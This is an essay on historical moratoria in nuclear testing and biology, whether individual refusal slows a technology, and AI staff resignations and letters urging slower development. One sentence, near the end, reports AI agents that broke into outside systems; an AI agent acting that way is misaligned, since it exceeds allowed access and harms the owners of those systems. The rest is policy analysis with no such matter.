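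Giving up weapons in return for weak security assurances can leave a country exposed. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It's unclear whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. But other governments will have noticed that the assurances didn't stop Russia from attacking.

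None of these cases shows a state giving up a weapon that its leaders expected to decide a conflict, while a rival was close to getting it and nothing else would protect them. Most of the states that held back from nuclear weapons were also latecomers, under pressure from states that already had the bomb. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it's easier to prevent an innovation than to stop others copying it, which would make non-proliferation the more impressive achievement. That may be right for commercial products, but South Korea and Taiwan depended on a patron that could abandon them, and the United States had no such patron in 1942 or 1950.

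Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the idea that states drop useless things. She argues that a machine that would probably destroy its maker is also useless, and that no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. People might still build it by mistake, so her argument depends on the builders seeing the danger. It also depends on their not expecting somebody else to build it anyway, because they would then have less to lose by taking the risk themselves, as in the race models.

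### The treaties in 2026

Nuclear-armed states now face fewer limits than at any time in decades. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes how the treaty's verification failed first. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and the war in Ukraine hindered efforts to restart them. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

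*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did, and says it got no answer. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) called unprecedented. They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so Beijing wants them to make deep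 cuts before it accepts a ceiling. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said. South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it had built itself, but no state has done so since.

The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties according to the United Nations (2026). Its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributed this to differences over disarmament, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blamed a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). However, the failure did not release any member from the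 treaty, and a withdrawal like North Korea's in 2003 would be a more serious sign of trouble.

Nuclear testing is unusual because restraint has lasted for decades without a treaty in force. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. China's last proven test was in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 35 have done so, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

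In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports interviews with specialists who warned that if the United States exploded a bomb, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so the moratorium on explosive tests protects an American lead. This benefit to the stronger side may help explain why the restraint has lasted.

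The United States suspects China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. A country can hide a small test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, which muffles the shock that seismometers pick up. On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off an underground explosion in Nevada to get better at detecting small tests. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the country's warheads, stressed that they used chemical explosives. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the suspicions about China. Russia has said that it won't test unless the United States does, but its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, thinks it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

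## How long have voluntary moratoria held?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and their moratorium lasted two years and ten months before the Soviet Union broke it. The current halt to nuclear testing is the second. Biologists have also paused dangerous work, usually for shorter periods. Their 1974 pause lasted until official rules replaced it, and the researchers themselves ended the 2012 one. No breach of either pause is known.

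### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The fallout alarmed people around the world, and President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing partly for the sake of his country's image. He told his advisers in 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviets.

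At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests unilaterally. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, before the moratorium began.

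The promises to halt nuclear testing were short and loose. In 1959 the United States extended its halt by two months, to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, as Time reported. Eisenhower then declared the United States free to resume, though it didn't. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

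Meanwhile the three governments tried to negotiate a permanent ban, and argued mostly about how to detect cheating. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, at first about 20 times a year. Kennedy eventually considered accepting five or six visits, but the Soviets would allow two or three at most. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

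The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev had told the weapon designers of the decision in July, and that he himself had objected. The Soviet Union exploded about 50 bombs that autumn. According to Time's *The Atom*, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviets were catching up in many areas.

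The Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961 fits the claim that rivals exploit restraint, but the United States was also close to resuming. Kennedy was already studying whether to resume when the Soviets did, according to an official American history posted by the advocacy group ICAAD, and American underground tests began within about two weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium may have postponed many tests rather than prevented them.

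The side that was behind broke the moratorium, and today's weaker nuclear powers have a similar reason to resume testing.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect these tests from a distance, so nobody needed to admit inspectors. They left underground testing legal, and it became routine. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. So the moratorium led to a lasting rule on the tests that were easiest to detect. The rule greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued through underground tests.

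### Recombinant DNA and the race for insulin

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, one of them telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria, and many other laboratories wanted to use it.

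Berg then chaired a committee that included Boyer and Cohen. In July 1974 it published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. The committee asked only for care with a third kind of experiment, which put other animal DNA into bacteria.

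They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They said the pause would last until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. Meanwhile, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, would set up a committee to write guidelines.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss those guidelines. On the day the meeting ended, the new NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules. The pause had lasted seven months when a government agency began to take it over. The full rules followed in June 1976. Many scientists had protested against the pause, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

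Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they worried about the hazards, and later because they could have lost the public's trust if someone broke the rules. In 1977 Congress was considering laws that would have been stricter and harder to change than the NIH rules. Even privately funded researchers followed the rules, although nothing obliged them to.

The rules came under more strain than the voluntary pause had. Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which meant getting bacteria to copy it. The main rivals were at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and at Harvard. The NIH rules allowed researchers to insert mammalian genes only into plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy) that the NIH director had certified. UCSF researchers had made a better plasmid, pBR322. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the director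 did not certify it until July.

Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher at UCSF, heard by telephone that the plasmid had been approved and began work, apparently unaware that certification was a separate step. A colleague cloning the gene for growth hormone did the same. They learned of the mistake on 4 February. The laboratory made no new clones after that, but it kept growing and examining existing ones until at least 3 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He repeated the work with a plasmid certified in April, and in May UCSF announced that it had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene ever cloned.

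UCSF didn't mention the breach, and the journal *Science* revealed it in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so fast, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The city council of Cambridge, where Harvard is, had also banned the research for several months.

People still disagree about how innocent the breach was. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found that UCSF researchers, driven by commercial interests, had knowingly kept using the products of the uncertified plasmid. The university disputed these findings, and its appeal was pending when Cook-Deegan wrote. But nobody in the case disputed that the breach happened or that it began by mistake.

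The race clearly made the rule harder to follow. The NIH committee met every three months, while the rival laboratories sometimes worked around the clock. But in this case the race did not make the work more dangerous. Tests later in 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and the one Ullrich used to comply with the rules was less safe.

The stakes had also changed since 1974, when the letter asked biologists to give up some months of interesting research and no gene-splicing industry existed. By 1977 a cloned gene could be worth patenting, and Boyer, who had signed the letter, had helped found the company Genentech.

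### Bird flu and the American funding pauses

The flu virus H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between people. By 2011 two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had each made versions of it that passed through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others copy the work, according to *Nature*'s *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

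On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. Both team leaders signed, and CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that they had promoted the idea, along with the chairman of the government's biosecurity board. In their letter, quoted in The Independent, the signers said that organisations and governments needed time to find solutions, but they did not concede that their laboratories were unsafe.

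The pause in H5N1 transmission research was meant to last sixty days but lasted a year. By October 2012 the team leaders were impatient. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) pointed out in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some governments had adopted a policy for overseeing such research, while others had decided not to. The Dutch advisers thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment was enough, but Canada required the highest. In January 2013 the researchers announced the end of the pause. They argued in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. Researchers who depended on American funding still had to wait for the United States to set its rules.

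This pause gives little support to the restraint claim, because it lasted six times as long as promised and no rival forced it to end. But the people who most wanted to resume the experiments decided when it was over, and they didn't need to persuade those who thought the experiments should never restart.

The United States government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. The government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Reviewers later approved work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

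The Biden administration wrote a broader policy to follow that system. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, until a new policy was ready. Officials missed his 120-day deadline for the new policy.

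A funding pause stops only people who need the money. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which means fertilising eggs outside the body. Private clinics did the research instead, and Cook-Deegan notes that the government lost its main means of influencing that research. High-security virus laboratories are expensive and have few private customers, so a halt to federal money probably stops more of their work than it did of IVF research.

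### Heritable gene editing

Most gene therapy changes only the patient. Editing an embryo, a sperm or an egg also changes any descendants, who have no say in it. In 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, urged their colleagues not to attempt this in patients. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

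Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that several laboratory studies have found it can cause large unintended changes in embryos, and possibly the loss of a whole chromosome. In early 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a formal worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, under which governments would promise not to allow it for a fixed period. Later that year a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

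He Jiankui's case resembles one from 1980, when the Californian doctor Martin Cline gave two patients experimental gene therapy in Israel and Italy while his university's review board was still considering his plan. Cline used recombinant DNA after telling the patients he would not. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan concludes that moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them. This is a serious limitation for heritable editing, since one person can create a child whose descendants will carry the change. But He Jiankui's work didn't set off a race. Chinese authorities punished him, other scientists condemned him, and no one else is known to have started a pregnancy with edited embryos.

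Cook-Deegan also observes that some moratoria are really "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The moratorium on heritable editing has partly become one. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, according to Hunt, and American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. Three scientific and industry bodies called for a 10-year moratorium in May 2025 and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In South Africa, the national research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the country began a wider consultation in October.

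The pressure now comes from companies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York firm that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Its head, Cathy Tie, hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Another firm, Preventive, works in San Francisco. Two others, Bootstrap Bio and Tie's earlier company Manhattan Genomics, have closed. A WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of the technology, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. They aren't evidence of restraint, because the founders had wanted to go on.

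Safety concerns, one of the original reasons for waiting, are also getting weaker. A newer technique called base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and two studies published in 2026 used it on human embryos with much greater precision. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was a non-starter, and that the new work restored the possibility of doing it as a treatment. But Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue for waiting because there is little medical need for it and nobody has settled the ethical questions.

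Firms can also move abroad to avoid national rules. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio was considering trials in Honduras, where American rules would not apply. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". A couple who want a healthy child would have good reason to travel, and a clinic abroad could earn money from them without publishing anything.

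### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. The immune system recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

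In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they don't believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. Several American funders have said they won't pay for such work. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among them, and contrasts it with the National Science Foundation, which awarded two related grants worth almost $4 million in 2019.

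Since then the scientists have mostly held meetings. They discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, 50 years after the original conference there, and more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment recommended in October 2025 that scientists and funders agree on a code of conduct and promise not to create mirror bacteria, which might prepare the way for government regulation.

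So far this restraint has required little sacrifice, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, but that will change. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already made several of the parts, according to BBC Science Focus. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and success would solve much of the problem of building a mirror cell too. The scientists who gave the warning have perhaps a decade to turn their agreement into rules, much longer than Berg had.

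### Which pauses became rules?

| What stopped | Who joined | How long it held | Who broke it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, from 1958 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 2 years 10 months | Soviet Union | Soviet tests; a partial ban followed in 1963 |
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, from 1974 | Biologists worldwide | 7 months to interim rules, 23 months to full ones | Nobody known; UCSF later broke the rules | NIH rules |
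| Making H5N1 more transmissible, from 2012 | 39 researchers, including both leading teams | 1 year | Nobody known | The researchers judged its aims met |
| US funding for making flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous, from 2014 | US government | 3 years 2 months | Nobody known | A system for reviewing projects |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos, from 2015 | Most scientists; about 70 countries by law | 3 years to the first known breach | He Jiankui | Still in place |
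| Building mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Authors of the warning, several funders | 2 years so far | Nobody known | Still in place |

Having few participants does not guarantee that a moratorium will hold. Only three governments joined the nuclear test moratorium, and one of them broke it, while biologists in many countries kept the 1974 pause. A small group does make agreement easier, as it did for flu, where the two teams that had done the disputed work both signed. But if the participants are enemies, a dispute over something else, such as Berlin, can still break the agreement.

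The ban on nuclear explosions in the atmosphere lasted because outsiders can detect them. Outsiders usually can't see into a biology laboratory, but biologists in the 1970s had to publish their discoveries to get credit for them. They had little to gain from breaching their moratorium in secret, and publishing the results would have damaged their reputations. That protection disappears when the reward comes from selling a product or having a weapon.

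Profit seems to have made pauses harder to keep. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security Newswire, suggests that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The insulin race only partly fits this pattern, since most laboratories obeyed the rules even when patents were at stake. Embryo editing will be a harder test of restraint because it has paying customers and investors. Mirror bacteria have no customers or investors, though mirror molecules may.

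The clearest difference is whether an institution was ready to take over the pause. The NIH could in 1975 because it funded the research and could stop funding anyone who ignored it. The flu researchers had no international equivalent, so when their pause ended, each country decided for itself how to proceed. The nuclear test moratorium had no such institution either, and the three governments could agree on a rule only where they needed no inspectors. National laws on heritable editing have led to one offender's punishment and kept American firms from going beyond the laboratory, but they can't stop a clinic in a country that permits such editing.

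These are only six cases, and the helpful conditions tend to occur together. In 1974 gene splicing had little commercial value and depended on public money, and its researchers were rewarded for publishing, so nobody can say which condition mattered most. Its hazards also turned out to be small. If the deferred experiments had proved dangerous, biologists would have had to give them up for good just as the technique was becoming valuable.

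## Does one person's refusal change the outcome?

Paul Berg's decision to drop his gene-splicing experiment hardly slowed the field, because other biologists soon had an easier method. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

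The excuse is a factual claim that may be true of some people and not others, depending on how many others could do the work and how keen they are to do it.

### How much one refusal subtracts

Suppose *n* actors could each build a technology, and each goes ahead with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one of them is certain to refuse, that chance falls by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that only this actor would have gone ahead.

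| Able actors | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that somebody does | The same after one refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 61% | 4 points |

The excuse is almost true when there are ten fairly willing actors, but it is much weaker when all ten are reluctant, because one refusal then lowers the chance that anyone goes ahead by about 40 times as much. For any number of actors *n*, a refusal matters most when each actor's chance of going ahead, *p*, is 1/*n*, so that on average one of them would go ahead.

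Rivals also watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. If one of five actors refuses publicly and this lowers each of the others' chance of going ahead from 50 to 40 per cent, the chance that somebody builds the technology drops from 97 to 87 per cent, about three times the drop from refusing quietly. But a refusal could also encourage the others, who now have one fewer competitor.

A refusal that can't prevent a technology may still delay it. Suppose five teams are working on it and each would need ten years on average, with the same chance of success in every year (an exponential waiting time). The first success comes after two years on average. If one team drops out, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. The delay would be five years if there were only two teams to begin with, and about 40 days if there were ten.

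These sums assume equal teams whose success depends largely on luck. If progress were steady and predictable, only the leading team could cause any delay by stopping, and the delay would equal its lead over the second team.

A six-month delay may or may not be useful. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a commenter who used to think that slowing AI down was pointless. He still thinks a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an early language model, would have changed nothing, but he now sees a point in slowing down because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster.

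Most people who face this choice are employees who make up a small part of one team. If one of the five teams loses one of its hundred equally useful researchers and slows by 1 per cent, the first success comes about a day and a half later. The company will also try to fill the post. It may have to pay more or accept someone less able, and whoever it hires leaves a gap somewhere else. So a resignation usually reduces the field's workforce, but by less than one worker.

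### Discoveries made twice

The best-known evidence that individuals are replaceable comes from discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 cases with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton argued that many discoveries with only one known discoverer belong in the same class, because other people were close to making them and gave up when they saw the result in print. He thought even a genius was replaceable, though replacing one might take several ordinary scientists.

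Fission fits the pattern well, since the groups in Paris and at Columbia detected the neutrons it releases within weeks of each other.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries include only those that more than one person made independently. Nobody knows how many other discoveries would have taken decades longer without the person who made them, so we can't use the lists to estimate how often a discoverer could have been replaced. The lists also count discoveries made several years apart as simultaneous. Darwin wrote a long essay on natural selection in 1844 and kept it back until Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. A fourteen-year delay would be a great success for anyone who wanted to hold back a weapon.

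An idea also needs a lot of further work before it becomes a working technology. One person can come up with natural selection, but training a frontier AI model takes an organisation willing to spend a fortune on something unproven. The journalist Karen Hao concludes in her history of OpenAI that no other company would have put that much money into large language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. She includes Google, whose researchers had invented the underlying design. Her conclusion looks a little too strong, since Google announced a model three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in April 2022. By then, though, there had been evidence from GPT-3 for nearly two years that making models larger worked. The people who built GPT-3 may have been hard to replace in 2019 and much easier to replace by 2022, partly because of their own work.

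### When the most hopeful actor decides

An actor's reasons for going ahead matter as well as the value of *p*. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who care only about the common good but disagree about whether some initiative would serve it. Each person estimates its value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Any of them can act without the others' consent, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

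Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. Nobody has become more reckless or more selfish, and the average estimate is as sound as before, but only the highest one counts. (If one of the four declines to act at all, the chance falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so in this setting a single refusal is worth a good deal.)

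One of their historical examples is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's design. By their account, four governments knew the design in the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the bomb.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone about to act alone should first consider why nobody else has. In one version of the model, where an initiative is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, two actors should each hold back unless their estimate of its value is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse affects people who don't make this allowance, and is not a flaw in groups as such. People who can't do the calculation can defer to a vote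 or an existing law.

If most people who could build a technology have decided against it, the one who would go ahead is more likely to be the one who has misjudged it. Copying that person's decision in advance makes little sense, which undermines the excuse that somebody else will build it anyway.

The curse also works in reverse. When an initiative needs everyone's agreement, as when any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, the most pessimistic member decides. An engineer who declines to work on AI has no such veto, and so doesn't impose a personal judgement on the world as a lone builder can. Someone whose refusal would stop a project has more reason to doubt their decision to refuse.

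Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, since dissidents acting alone started much of what people now regard as progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War when most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. However, many of the famous cases involve people publishing information or defying an authority, and the average result of acting alone is a poor guide to whether someone should take an action that might kill everyone.

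The model fits AI only in part. It assumes that the actors err independently, but AI companies hire from each other and read the same research. It also assumes that the value of the initiative doesn't depend on who undertakes it, which Anthropic's staff deny. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher there, says they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If they are right, building first could be correct even for people who wish that nobody would build. But every developer can believe this about itself, and at most one of them can be right.

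### Leaving and speaking out

Leaving a project takes labour away from it, while speaking out may change what other people do. People often do both, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

Google lost very little labour when Hinton left. He was 75, and the company released Gemini, its competitor to ChatGPT, that December. Leaving also got people to listen to him. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to think about the effect on Google, and he has been one of the most prominent people warning about AI ever since.

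Someone who leaves one developer often goes to another. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders about priorities. He then joined Anthropic. The move may well have put his skills to better use, but the field did not lose them. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI, several of them over safety. People who resign on grounds of conscience can speed a technology up if they start a competitor. In the model with exponential waiting times, a fifth team brings the first success forward from two and a half years to two.

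On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and he did not join a rival. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from most of its data, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and asked researchers who stayed whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Nolan also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader there, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

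Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't said what anybody should do. He probably wouldn't have reached so many people without resigning. Six weeks earlier, he had already joined more than a thousand people in signing a public letter about the pace of AI. But people also listened to Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs.

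The effect on the companies is much harder to see. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation ever, and on 30 November it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists Coxon's resignation among the pressures behind the recent moves towards restraint, but it also lists AI agents that broke into outside systems, which would have alarmed the companies anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the same letter as Coxon in July, so he can't have needed the resignation to persuade him that pace was a problem.

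### Staff who act together

In the strongest display of employees' power in AI so far, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive, Sam Altman, his job back within days of his dismissal. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted Altman out, reportedly signed it too.

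According to OpenAI's summary of a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Many people still remember the firing as an attempt to slow AI down for the sake of safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave Fortune (2024) an account in which safety was involved indirectly. She had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. She says Altman was furious and then lied to other directors to get her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him.

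So the episode is poor evidence on whether a board can stop dangerous work, since this board wasn't trying to, but it does show what would stand in the way. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported that Microsoft had offered every employee a job in a new unit under him. If they had all gone, the same people would have done much the same work for a different owner. The offer also meant that staff risked little by threatening to leave, which made the threat believable, and investors were putting pressure on the board too. Staff who threatened to stop AI work altogether would have had neither the job offer nor the investors' support.

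Staff can use the same power to restrain a company. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract.

The letter that Coxon signed in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, in case they are needed. A copy of the list of signatories from the first day has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within about a day.

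The bosses' endorsement is a kind of success, but it also suggests that they gave up nothing by supporting the letter. The signers don't ask the companies to do anything or say what they will do themselves if Washington ignores them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling", according to thezvi. The letter's defenders reply that its mildness made it possible for so many senior people to sign.

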